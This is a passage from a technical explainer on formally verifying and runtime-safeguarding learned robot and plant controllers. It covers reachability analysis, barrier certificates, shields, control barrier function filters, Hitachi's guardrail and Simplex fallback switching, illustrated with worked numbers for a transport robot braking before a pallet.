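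Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. Even so, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These counts include reported violations that lacked the required counterexample. One set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report proofs incorrectly. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of having tools output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. For now, an engineer who needs to rely on a result can run two verifiers that use different methods and investigate any disagreement.

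### Closing the loop

Even an exact answer about the network's output doesn't establish that the robot is safe. A speed of 1 m/s is within the specification, but a robot moving that fast 0.1 m from the pallet would hit it within one control period. The verifier also needs a model of how the robot moves. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term neural network control system for a network together with the plant it controls, which engineers usually describe with differential equations.

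For the two-unit policy, suppose the robot reaches the commanded speed at once and holds it for 0.2 s. The distance then changes by a simple rule:

x_next = x − 0.2u

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's output for that set. It puts those bounds into the plant equations to enclose every state the robot could be in one control period later, then repeats the calculation from there. The enclosure is an over-approximation: it contains every state the modelled robot can reach and usually some that it can't. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the time analysed. If one does, the robot may really be able to reach that state, or the enclosure may just be too loose.

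The looseness can grow quickly. In the table, the robot starts between 0.9 and 1.0 m from the pallet. The middle column uses the exact relation between distance and speed. The last column uses the exact range of speeds in each period but does not match each speed to its distance, so it also combines the shortest distance with the highest speed.

| Time | Exact range of distances | Range without the relation |
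|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.90 to 1.00 m | 0.90 to 1.00 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.72 to 0.80 m | 0.70 to 0.82 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.37 to 0.41 m | 0.29 to 0.49 m |
| 1.6 s | 0.15 to 0.17 m | −0.06 to 0.37 m |

The exact range narrows by a fifth in every period, while the loose range widens by a fifth. After eight periods the loose range includes negative distances, so the calculation can no longer rule out a collision, even though the robot is never in danger. Practical tools therefore keep track of formulas that link the network's output to the state. They also divide the initial set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately, which improves precision but multiplies the computation.

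*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks at VNN-COMP. In one problem, which resembles the robot's approach to the pallet, a car follows another car that suddenly brakes, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

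A drone problem with 12 state variables was much harder. The tool CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller brings the drone to the right height. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting positions and speeds into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each starting value to a hundredth of its original width.

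No tool solved the spacecraft-docking problem. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it nears its target, much like the robot's braking condition. Simulations suggest that it does, but CORA's enclosure grows out of control over the 40 seconds the analysis must cover. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to the curved shape of the speed limit than to the controller, which has only two hidden layers. The four tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach was much faster on several of them.

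Training can make a controller easier to verify. In one problem, a robot has six seconds to drive to a goal without hitting an obstacle, with a new command every 0.2 s. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second controller. Plant engineers should therefore decide before training begins whether they intend to prove anything about the controller.

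All these controllers are feedforward networks, whose output depends only on the current input. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) contrasts them with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. To analyse a recurrent network, the verifier has to treat the network's memory as part of the state, which adds variables to enclose.

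### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, and its errors grow with every step. A barrier certificate avoids both problems. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative in every initial state.
2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the policy's next command.

The system then starts on the safe side of the barrier and can never cross it, however long it runs. The verifier checks one step from every state on the safe side and does not need to follow any trajectory. (For equations in continuous time, the third condition limits how B may change at the boundary.)

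For the two-unit policy, B can be −x, because a negative distance means a collision. The first two conditions hold immediately. For the third, the commanded speed in m/s is never greater than the distance in metres, so the next distance is at least x − 0.2x = 0.8x and can't be negative. The same argument applies to every future step. Knowing only that the speed never exceeds 1 m/s wouldn't be enough, because the proof needs the relation between speed and distance.

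With acceleration commands, a natural choice is the spare distance from the braking condition with its sign reversed:

B = v²/(2b) − d

At 1.0 m and 1.6 m/s, a command of +1 m/s² raises B from −0.36 m to +0.15 m within one period. This violates the third condition, so the verifier can return the starting state as a counterexample. Engineers would learn before deployment that the policy can put the robot in a position where it cannot stop in time.

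A failed check doesn't always mean the policy is unsafe, because another choice of B might have worked. Finding a suitable B is the hard part. For simple equipment, engineers can derive it from physics. For more complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as B and then verify it.

The certificate problems at VNN-COMP work this way. They come from a collection of nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each problem combines the certificate, the policy and the plant model in a single network. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples for the other six. A learned certificate can therefore be wrong, but a proof that it is valid doesn't depend on how the certificate was trained.

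The drone-stability problems use a Lyapunov function, which is similar to a barrier function. Its value must fall as the system settles. Only two tools solved all 80 problems. The others found at most nine counterexamples and no proofs, so success depends heavily on the choice of verifier. Barrier functions can also correct individual commands during operation, in which case the policy itself needs no proof.

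### Industrial controllers and large models

Besides the power-grid networks, VNN-COMP 2026 includes three industrial networks from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier. These three use sensor data to estimate how long a mechanical component will last, but they don't choose actions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems about them. The power-grid networks do propose settings, but the proofs cover small changes around known demand levels and don't include a model of how the grid responds over time. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies published up to mid-2025, lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

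A low-level policy like the transport robot's is a good candidate for a proof. It has two inputs and one output, the equations describing the robot are simple, and tools have verified larger controllers within seconds. BCOOLER's networks would be harder to verify. They handle 50 measurements and 12 settings, whereas the largest controller in the ARCH-COMP problems has 12 inputs and six outputs. A cooling plant is also harder to model exactly than a braking robot.

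Large vision-language-action models appear to be far beyond what current verification methods can handle. They use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and the transformers in the VNN-COMP vision problems have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. These networks sort small images into ten categories, and the property to be verified covers changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value. A model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times larger, and its output feeds into a robot's motion instead of a list of categories.

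Even a faster verifier would need a precise definition of the inputs to check. For the two-unit policy, the input region is "any distance from 0 to 2 m". For a model with a camera, it would be "any image of a pallet between 0 and 2 m away", which nobody can write as ranges of pixel values. The written instruction is another input with no obvious boundary. Even a small model like Hitachi's, with hundreds of thousands of parameters, has this problem, although the competition includes networks of that size.

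### When a proof lapses

A proof applies to only one set of weights. Suppose retraining changed the two-unit policy slightly, to u = ReLU(x) − 0.9 × ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, the output would be 1.1 m/s and the robot would exceed its limit. The old proof would not rule this out, because it covers a different function. The plant therefore has to run the verifier again after every update, which is easy if the proof takes three seconds but impractical if it takes days.

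Changes made without retraining can matter too. Most verifiers treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, but the controller rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a limit can appear or disappear depending on how the software does the arithmetic. Engineers who convert a network to lower precision to fit it on a motor controller should verify the converted version and leave a margin for rounding.

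A wrong plant model also undermines the proof. The proof for the two-unit policy assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. If the robot can brake at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, but the policy starts to slow it only 1 m from the pallet.

A problem from ARCH-COMP shows that a verification result can depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. A network has to swing a pendulum into a target range within half a second and keep it there. Three tools modeled the controller as holding each command for 0.05 s, as the specification states, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can model only a controller that updates its command continuously. Under that assumption the same network fails, and a simulation from one corner of the initial set misses the target range.

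Assumptions about people have the same effect. In another ARCH-COMP problem, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The aircraft stay apart for two of the four starting vertical speeds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the least favourable.

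## Correcting or blocking individual commands

A plant can run an unverified policy if a checker examines every command before it reaches the motor. The checker uses the current state estimate to compute the state that the proposed command would lead to, and lets the command through only if that state is recoverable. It doesn't need to inspect the network's internals.

The transport robot is 1.0 m from the pallet, moving toward it at 1.6 m/s, and its policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², which would leave it unable to stop in time. If the policy picks from a fixed list of actions, a shield can block this one and allow only safe ones. If the policy can output any acceleration, a safety filter can replace +1 m/s² with the nearest safe value.

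### Shields for a fixed list of actions

Suppose the policy has only three commands to choose from.

| Command for 0.2 s | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Braking distance needed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 0.66 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | Blocks |
| Hold speed | 0.68 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | Permits |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.72 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.36 m | Permits |

This is easy because the shield can use the braking formula to determine which states are recoverable. Most equipment has no such formula, so an algorithm has to find the recoverable states in a model that lists every state and what each action does there.

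A coarser model of the robot shows how the algorithm works. The robot moves along a row of cells at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves at the resulting speed. The algorithm starts by marking every collision as unsafe. It then marks each state in which every available action leads to a marked state, and repeats this until a round marks no new states.

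In the first round, the algorithm marks speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with none or one, because the robot would hit the pallet even if it slowed down. In the second round, it adds speed 3 with two free cells. From there the robot can slow to 2 and use up both cells without touching the pallet, but that leaves it at speed 2 with no free cells, which is already marked. The third round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The shield now blocks any action that leads to one of these four states. For example, at speed 2 with four free cells, it blocks acceleration, which would leave the robot at speed 3 with one free cell.

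In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) extend the method to surroundings that act on their own. Their example is a delivery drone flying between buildings in wind that may push it off course. They treat the wind as an opponent in a game, so a state is dangerous if, whatever the drone does, some gust could force it towards a crash. One cell in their grid is dangerous because the drone can fly north or east from it, and the wind can divert it into the same building either way. An absolute shield of this kind guarantees that the drone never crashes, as long as the model includes everything the real wind does.

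The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and a model can easily have too many states for current tools. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, while Könighofer and colleagues say current tools can handle billions of states. Engineers can shrink a shield's model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination or the robot's customer order.

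### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield can be too strict to be useful. If any sensor might fail at any moment, and a failure could cause a collision, the shield would have to stop the robot from ever moving. A probabilistic shield permits an action if, after taking it, the robot could still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. The step limit is necessary because an event with a small but constant probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

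The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over a long run can far exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with two actions: A, which is harmless, and B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. At each step the shield permits B, because the robot could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. A policy that chooses B all four times therefore passes every check, although its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent.

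The same arithmetic applies to the transport robot, which makes 144,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If each decision added a new one-in-a-million risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision per shift would be about 13 per cent. A shield could instead track the risk already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues consider this approach conservative and hard to compute. It also blocks actions because of past risks that caused no harm.

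### Shielding during training and after it

A reinforcement learning policy has to try actions to learn their effects, so it is more dangerous during training than afterwards. A shield can protect the equipment in both phases, and it can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which suits learning algorithms that accept such a list. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but the policy can learn from the wrong action. For example, if the policy proposes acceleration, the shield brakes instead and the robot receives a reward for a clean stop, the algorithm may credit the acceleration. Assigning the reward to the action the robot actually carried out fixes this.

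Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly among buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model assumed would try to ram it. With an absolute shield, the delivery drone never crashed during training and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time. An unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid most collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes. The absence of crashes with the shield was expected, since the shield's model covered everything that could happen in the simulation. The faster learning is more informative because it shows that the shield had taken over the hardest part of the task.

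In their second test, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone on each move, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the two shields that allowed some risk produced faster learning and higher rewards than either the zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way round a building, while the other two let it use the gap between the buildings if it stayed slightly farther from the walls.

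Both tests used small grids. An earlier survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), cites a larger study that used 43 safety properties written for 31 Atari video games, and describes the resulting agents as the safest game-playing agents available at the time. Applications in robotics and driving came later. None of these results comes from a working plant.

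A policy trained with a shield should keep running with it after training, because the shield prevents every collision and the policy can succeed without learning to avoid them. For example, a transport robot whose shield always braked for it might approach every pallet at full speed and still appear safe until someone switched the shield off.

### Control barrier functions

Most motors accept a continuous range of commands, so the checker can look for the nearest safe value instead of blocking the command outright. A control barrier function, h, measures how far the equipment is from the edge of the recoverable states. For the robot, it is the spare distance from the braking condition:

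h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the barrier certificate B from the previous section with its sign reversed, so positive values are now the safe ones. A certificate proves something about one particular policy. A control barrier function places a condition on the command, whatever policy produced it:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The spare distance h may shrink, but no faster than γ times its present value. The gain γ, measured per second, determines how late the filter intervenes. Close to the edge, h is near zero, so it can decrease only very slowly.

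To turn this into a limit on the acceleration u, note that the distance to the pallet shrinks at v metres per second while the braking distance grows at vu/b. The condition becomes

−v − vu/b ≥ −γh, or u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each control period:

minimise (u − u_policy)²

subject to u ≤ b(γh/v − 1) and −2 ≤ u ≤ 1

A safe command passes through unchanged, because the minimum is then at u = u_policy. An unsafe one is changed only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. Full braking, u = −b, makes the left side of the condition zero, so a solution always exists while h is positive and the brakes work as modelled.

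If the equipment takes several commands at once, finding the nearest safe command becomes a quadratic program, a standard problem with fast solvers. The designer then has to decide what "nearest" means. If a robot can steer as well as change speed, the filter might make it slow down or swerve, depending on how many degrees of steering the designer counts as equal to 1 m/s² of acceleration.

### What happens between two commands

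In the example state, h is 0.36 m. With a gain of 5 per second, the largest permitted acceleration is 2 × (5 × 0.36/1.6 − 1) = +0.25 m/s², and the filter sends that instead of +1.

The condition assumes that the controller updates its command continuously, but the robot holds each command for 0.2 s. After one period at +0.25 m/s², the robot is 0.675 m from the pallet, moving at 1.65 m/s, and needs about 0.681 m to stop, which is about 6 mm more than it has. Even with full braking from then on, it touches the pallet at 0.15 m/s. Contact at that speed would not destroy the pallet, but the filter no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time. The error arises because the filter calculated how fast the spare distance was shrinking only at the start of the period, and the distance then shrank faster as the robot sped up.

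The choice of gain can make the error much larger.

| Gain | Largest permitted command | Spare distance after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | −1.10 m/s² | 0.23 m |
| 4 per second | −0.20 m/s² | 0.08 m |
| 5 per second | +0.25 m/s² | −0.006 m |
| 10 per second | +1 m/s² (the robot's maximum) | −0.15 m |

At a gain of 10, the filter passes the policy's command unchanged, and the robot is certain to hit the pallet. The formula is correct at every instant, but the motor controller applies it only at intervals.

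A safer test uses the spare distance at the end of the period. After 0.2 s at acceleration u, the robot is 0.68 − 0.02u metres from the pallet and moving at 1.6 + 0.2u metres per second. It can still stop if

0.68 − 0.02u ≥ (1.6 + 0.2u)²/4

which simplifies to u² + 18u − 4 ≤ 0. The largest solution is −9 + √85, or about +0.22 m/s². Checking the end of the period is enough here, because the spare distance falls throughout the period unless the robot brakes fully.

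The answer is exact but produces an unpleasant ride. The robot accelerates gently for one period, uses up all its spare distance, and then has to brake fully until it stops with its bumper against the pallet. Designers can avoid this by requiring the robot to keep part of its spare distance as a margin in every period. If it must keep half, the first command drops from +0.22 to about −0.81 m/s², so the robot slows down earlier and more smoothly.

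As with barrier certificates, the hard part is finding a suitable h. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes a method that computes barrier functions automatically but can produce only linear ones, which are easy to work with but overly cautious. For the robot, a linear rule has the form d ≥ cv. To keep full braking from 1.6 m/s within the rule, c must be at least 1.6/2 = 0.8 s. The robot would then need 1.28 m at that speed, twice its actual braking distance, and the rule would already count the example state as unsafe.

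### Predictive safety filters

In each control period, a predictive safety filter searches for a backup trajectory, a sequence of commands that starts close to the command the policy proposes and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the filter finds one, it sends the first command and stores the rest. The backup proves that the next state is recoverable, so the filter doesn't need a formula for the recoverable states.

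For the transport robot, the filter would test +1 m/s² followed by full braking. Every such sequence hits the pallet, so the filter would lower the first command until a sequence avoids it. The result is +0.22 m/s², the same as in the exact calculation. The search has to cover six periods, one for the policy's command and five for braking to a stop.

With only one robot and one pallet, the braking formula gives the same number as the search with less work. The search is more useful when the equipment has several ways to return to safety. For a robot that can steer, the backup might be a turn into an empty aisle, and the filter could then approve a speed that the braking condition rejects. For a cooling system, the backup might be a sequence of fan and valve settings that brings the temperatures back within limits, which nobody could write as a short formula.

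The drawback is that the filter has to solve a planning problem before every deadline. In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues describe a related shield that analyses the next few steps while the equipment is running. Its computing time has no guaranteed upper limit, so they recommend it only where the system can pause without harm, which the transport robot can't do at 1.6 m/s.

The stored backup solves this problem, at least in the model. Suppose the filter approves "hold speed" in one period and stores the braking sequence that follows. In the next period, the robot is 0.68 m from the pallet and the solver runs out of time. The filter sends the first stored command, full braking, and the robot stops with 0.04 m to spare. This also works if the solver fails for another reason, as long as the robot is where the previous calculation predicted.

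### Hitachi's guardrail

Hitachi announced an industrial version of this approach on 15 September 2026. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, the guardrail has some parts that work at design time and others that work during operation.

At design time, software organises the plant's specifications and structural data into a graph that links equipment, functions and controls. It uses the graph to analyse hazards and extract safety constraints. Engineers then express these constraints as conditions on quantities such as stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance to obstacles. During operation, a control barrier function tests each command from the AI against the conditions. If a command fails, the guardrail corrects it, keeping it as close as possible to the original. If no correction is enough, a safety device on a separate system stops the equipment.

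Correcting commands is meant to keep the equipment running. A simpler checker that triggers the emergency stop whenever a command looks dangerous would halt the transport robot 0.36 m from the pallet, possibly until someone came to reset it. A barrier filter would slow the robot and let it continue its job. Hitachi simulated an automated driving system that shares its surroundings with people, and claims that the guardrail caused 89 per cent fewer excessive stops than conventional emergency-stop control.

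The claim is plausible but hard to evaluate, because Mynavi News gives the percentage without the number of simulated runs, the definition of an excessive stop or the number of collisions. The number of collisions matters most, since a filter that let every command through would eliminate excessive stops. The baseline is also easy to beat. A fairer comparison would be with a conventional controller that slows the vehicle in steps as an obstacle gets closer.

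An earlier project for Hitachi did measure both sides of the trade-off. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes how Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, added several protective and monitoring measures around a reinforcement-learning planner for a robot arm. The arm had to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in different ways. The institute counted how many of 10,000 simulated scenarios ended safely and how many ended with the job done.

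Every measure made the arm safer, and combining them worked better than using any one alone, which suggests that they caught different faults. In some scenarios, the combination was too cautious and intervened when the planner would have finished safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but whether a factory would agree depends on how much lost production time costs it.

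### Learned checkers

All these methods need a state estimate and a model of the equipment. A vision-language-action model supplies neither, so some researchers train a second network to judge its commands directly from the camera images. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker for blocks of five robot-arm commands. It takes the instruction, the images, the arm's position and the proposed block, and outputs the probability that the block is valid. If the probability is too low, the checker rejects the block and the vision-language-action model generates another.

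The labels for the training examples came automatically from a critic, a network trained during reinforcement learning to estimate how well a task would go from any state. A block counted as valid if the critic's estimate exceeded a threshold after a penalty was subtracted for any collision or dropped object that soon followed. "Valid" therefore combines safety with progress on the task, and the critic's errors carry over into the labels.

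On about 100,000 test blocks, the checker accepted 2.0 per cent of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9 per cent of the valid ones. The published rates are consistent with each other only if about 11 per cent of the blocks were invalid. Sun and colleagues report 20 per cent, so at least one of their figures must be wrong.

Even if the error rates are right, they are high for a safety device. A robot that carried out one block per second would run 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. If 5 per cent were invalid, roughly the share in the original training data, the checker would miss about 29 invalid blocks per shift and reject more than 1,300 valid ones. Many of the 29 would only waste time, but the error rates don't show how many would cause a collision.

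*Pre-VLA* also differs from a safety filter in how it handles rejections. After rejecting five blocks in a row, it runs the one with the best predicted score, even though all five were classified as invalid. It also leaves the first 20 steps of each task unchecked, to avoid blocking necessary preparation. These choices suit a system meant to finish more tasks. In four sets of simulated tasks, with 10,000 attempts each, average success rose from 30.8 to 37.6 per cent. Picking at random among the candidate blocks brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the checker's assessments and not just from generating extra candidates.

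A single check took 184 milliseconds on average, which would leave the transport robot 16 milliseconds of its control period for everything else. The average decision, including the time to generate new blocks, took 1.1 seconds, up from 0.6.

As with whole plans, a learned checker can catch problems that the formal checker doesn't cover, such as a badly gripped part. For individual commands, though, it should run before the barrier filter, because otherwise it could trigger a new block after the filter had approved the old one.

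### When no command satisfies the constraints

The optimisation inside a filter can fail when the equipment is already outside the recoverable states. Suppose a new scan shows that the pallet is 0.60 m away, not 1.0 m, while the robot is still moving at 1.6 m/s. Then h is −0.04 m, and with a gain of 5 the barrier condition requires braking of at least 2.25 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 2 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution.

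A badly written filter might return an error at this point and leave the motor with its previous command, so the robot would hit the pallet at 1.6 m/s or more. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to 0.4 m/s. The filter therefore needs a defined response for states that should never occur. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action still available. Designers of barrier filters often implement the second option by adding a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition but with a very large penalty. The solver then violates it as little as possible, which here means braking fully.

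Giving every constraint slack is risky because the filter may then let equipment come slightly closer to a person to avoid a large violation of a comfort limit. The designer should allow slack only in limits that the equipment can break without hurting anyone, and rank the rest. No solver setting can resolve a conflict in the specification itself, as when a fire door must close but a person is standing in it.

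### Safe but stuck

A filter can also cause a deadlock, in which each of its decisions is correct but the robot stays still and never completes its task. If an abandoned crate blocks the aisle and the policy keeps outputting a command to drive forward, the nearest safe command is always zero, so the pallet is never delivered. This happens even when the aisle on the left is free, because the filter minimises the change to the current command and does not take the route into account.

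Two robots at a crossing can deadlock if each has its own shield and each shield assumes that the other robot might do anything, because neither shield will let its robot enter. A single shield for both robots avoids this by stopping one and letting the other pass. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes a version for groups of learning agents that changes the actions of as few agents as possible. This version needs a reliable connection between the robots and a model of their combined states, which grows quickly with each added robot. With 1,000 states each, two robots have a million combinations and four have a trillion. A fixed rule about who goes first is cruder but needs much less communication and computation.

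The simplest remedy for a single robot is to send the filter's corrections back to the planner. If the corrections show that the filter has replaced "forward" with "stop" for the last three seconds, the planner can look for another route or call an operator. A predictive filter can sometimes find the way out by itself if its search looks far enough ahead and rewards progress.

Shields can also prevent some dead ends. A shield can't enforce an open-ended goal such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", but it can forbid any state from which arrival is impossible, for example because the battery is too low. This keeps arrival possible but doesn't guarantee it. Könighofer and colleagues note that the policy must also keep trying different actions, so that it eventually finds one that works.

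### When the model is wrong

The guarantee of a shield or filter applies only to the system as modeled. Suppose the filter assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s², but a worn brake delivers only 1.6 m/s². The filter still approves an acceleration of +0.22 m/s², and the robot hits the pallet at 0.74 m/s despite braking as hard as it can. No alarm sounds before the collision because the filter's calculations are correct for the modeled robot.

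A filter designed for 1.6 m/s² would have commanded the robot to slow down at about 0.56 m/s² in the first period, and the robot would have stopped in time. Designers add the same worst-case margin to the braking condition, and absolute shields apply the idea to wind and other vehicles.

Alternatively, the filter can detect the error during operation by comparing the measured loss of speed after each braking command with the predicted loss. If the robot should have slowed by 0.4 m/s in one period but slowed by only 0.32 m/s, the filter can lower its value of b at once. This works only if the robot brakes before it needs to, so a short brake test at the start of each shift is worth the few seconds it takes.

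The 2022 survey describes a more formal version by Fulton and Platzer, who combine a set of actions proven safe with a monitor that checks whether the surroundings still behave as the proof assumes. The policy may choose only from the proven actions as long as those assumptions hold. If they fail, the proof no longer applies and the policy may also choose other actions. The method can then reward the policy for steering back towards states that the model describes. This reduces the danger but doesn't guarantee safety, and an industrial robot would more likely stop.

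### Reducing the cost to the task

Every correction moves the equipment away from the behavior the policy learned. If the policy was trained without the filter, a corrected command can lead to states it wasn't trained on, where it proposes worse commands and triggers more corrections. Training the policy with the filter in place largely avoids this.

The survey also describes a method by Nageshrao and colleagues that records each situation in which a short look-ahead check changed the policy's action. The method replays these situations in training, so the policy learns to avoid them more quickly. Another option is to reduce the reward slightly for each correction. The weakness of penalties matters less here, because the filter still blocks unsafe actions that the policy hasn't learned to avoid.

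With a probabilistic shield, designers can adjust the threshold as the policy improves. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that tighten when a policy begins to explore risky areas and relax as it becomes more skilled. But a learning algorithm that would find the best policy without a shield is guaranteed to do so with one only if the shield's corrections stay the same throughout learning. Changing the threshold during learning therefore removes that guarantee.

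## Handing control to a simpler controller

A safety filter has to calculate a corrected command whenever the policy proposes an unsafe one. A simpler kind of checker passes the policy's commands through unchanged while the equipment can still recover, and otherwise gives control to a fallback controller, which is simple, trusted, and only has to keep the equipment safe.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method for linear programming). It dates from the 1990s, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process control. An advanced controller, here the learned policy, normally runs the equipment. A monitor checks the state and determines when the fallback controller must take over.

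Only the monitor and the fallback need a proof, and the proof remains valid when engineers retrain the policy because it doesn't depend on how the policy works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to be able to do the same job. The transport robot's fallback can be a few lines of code that brake at 2 m/s² until the robot stops. Engineers can check this code completely, although it can't collect a pallet.

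### The switching rule

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a collision. In each control period, it switches if any command the policy could issue in the next period might make it impossible for the fallback to recover. A fallback may be less capable than the best possible sequence of actions, but the robot's fallback is as good as any because nothing stops the robot sooner than full braking.

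The worst command the robot's policy could issue is the maximum acceleration, a. After one period T, the robot has covered vT + aT²/2 metres and its speed is v + aT. The policy may therefore stay in control only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 1.6 m/s, the right side is 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.81 = 1.15 m. The pallet is only 1.0 m away, so the monitor switches to the fallback, which brakes fully and stops the robot 0.36 m from the pallet. In the same state, the exact safety filter would still allow an acceleration of 0.22 m/s².

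This rule ignores the command the policy proposes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a less cautious version that predicts the next state under the proposed command and switches only if that state is unrecoverable. The table compares the commands that reach the motor in the example state.

| Checker | Policy proposes +1 m/s² | Policy proposes to hold speed |
|---|---|---|
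| Exact safety filter | +0.22 m/s² | Hold speed |
| Switch based on the proposed command | −2 m/s² | Hold speed |
| Switch based on any possible command | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

Under the most cautious rule, the monitor needs only the distance and speed, so it still works if the policy issues several commands between two checks.

Switching is also simpler than filtering because it needs no optimisation, which could run out of time or have no solution. Engineers can test its single response on the factory floor. But switching lowers availability, meaning the robot spends less time doing its job. Braking to a standstill and then covering the last 0.36 m takes at least 1.8 s, whereas the fastest safe approach takes about 1.0 s. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that abrupt switching can wear out actuators.

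Few machines have such a formula. For the rest, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it reaches a known safe state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that noise affects these predictions more as they get longer.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a cruder method, which keeps a margin equal to the largest possible change in one period. The robot's spare distance can shrink by at most 2.7 m per second in the next period, so the margin is 0.54 m, slightly more than the 0.51 m the robot would lose under full acceleration.

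### Returning control

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until someone turned it back on. This is reasonable after a software fault, but an operator would often have to re-enable a policy that misjudges one approach in a hundred. Newer versions return control to the advanced controller automatically.

The simplest way to return control to the robot's policy is to do it as soon as the switching rule permits. The table shows the result if the policy always proposes +1 m/s².

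| Time | Distance | Speed | Distance the rule requires | In control | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 1.6 m/s | 1.15 m | Fallback | −2 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 0.72 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.75 m | Fallback | −2 m/s² |
| 0.4 s | 0.52 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.43 m | Policy | +1 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 0.34 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.58 m | Fallback | −2 m/s² |
| 0.8 s | 0.18 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.30 m | Fallback | −2 m/s² |

The robot can always stop, but it lurches towards the pallet, alternating between full braking and full acceleration. Engineers call this chatter. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control to the learned planner stricter than the condition for letting the planner keep it.

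Phan and colleagues used a simpler fallback controller for a simulated rover that drives around obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned policy gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. To get that far away, the fallback brakes, turns the rover to a clear heading and drives off.

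That condition wouldn't suit the transport robot, because it has to approach the pallet and a fallback that only brakes can't increase the distance. Its monitor could instead keep the fallback in control until the robot stops, which Hobbs and colleagues call a latched design. The robot then starts again from 0.36 m. A policy that always accelerates would soon trigger another switch, so latching reduces chatter but doesn't remove its cause. Alternatively, the monitor could simulate the policy for several periods and return control only if the policy would not trigger a switch.

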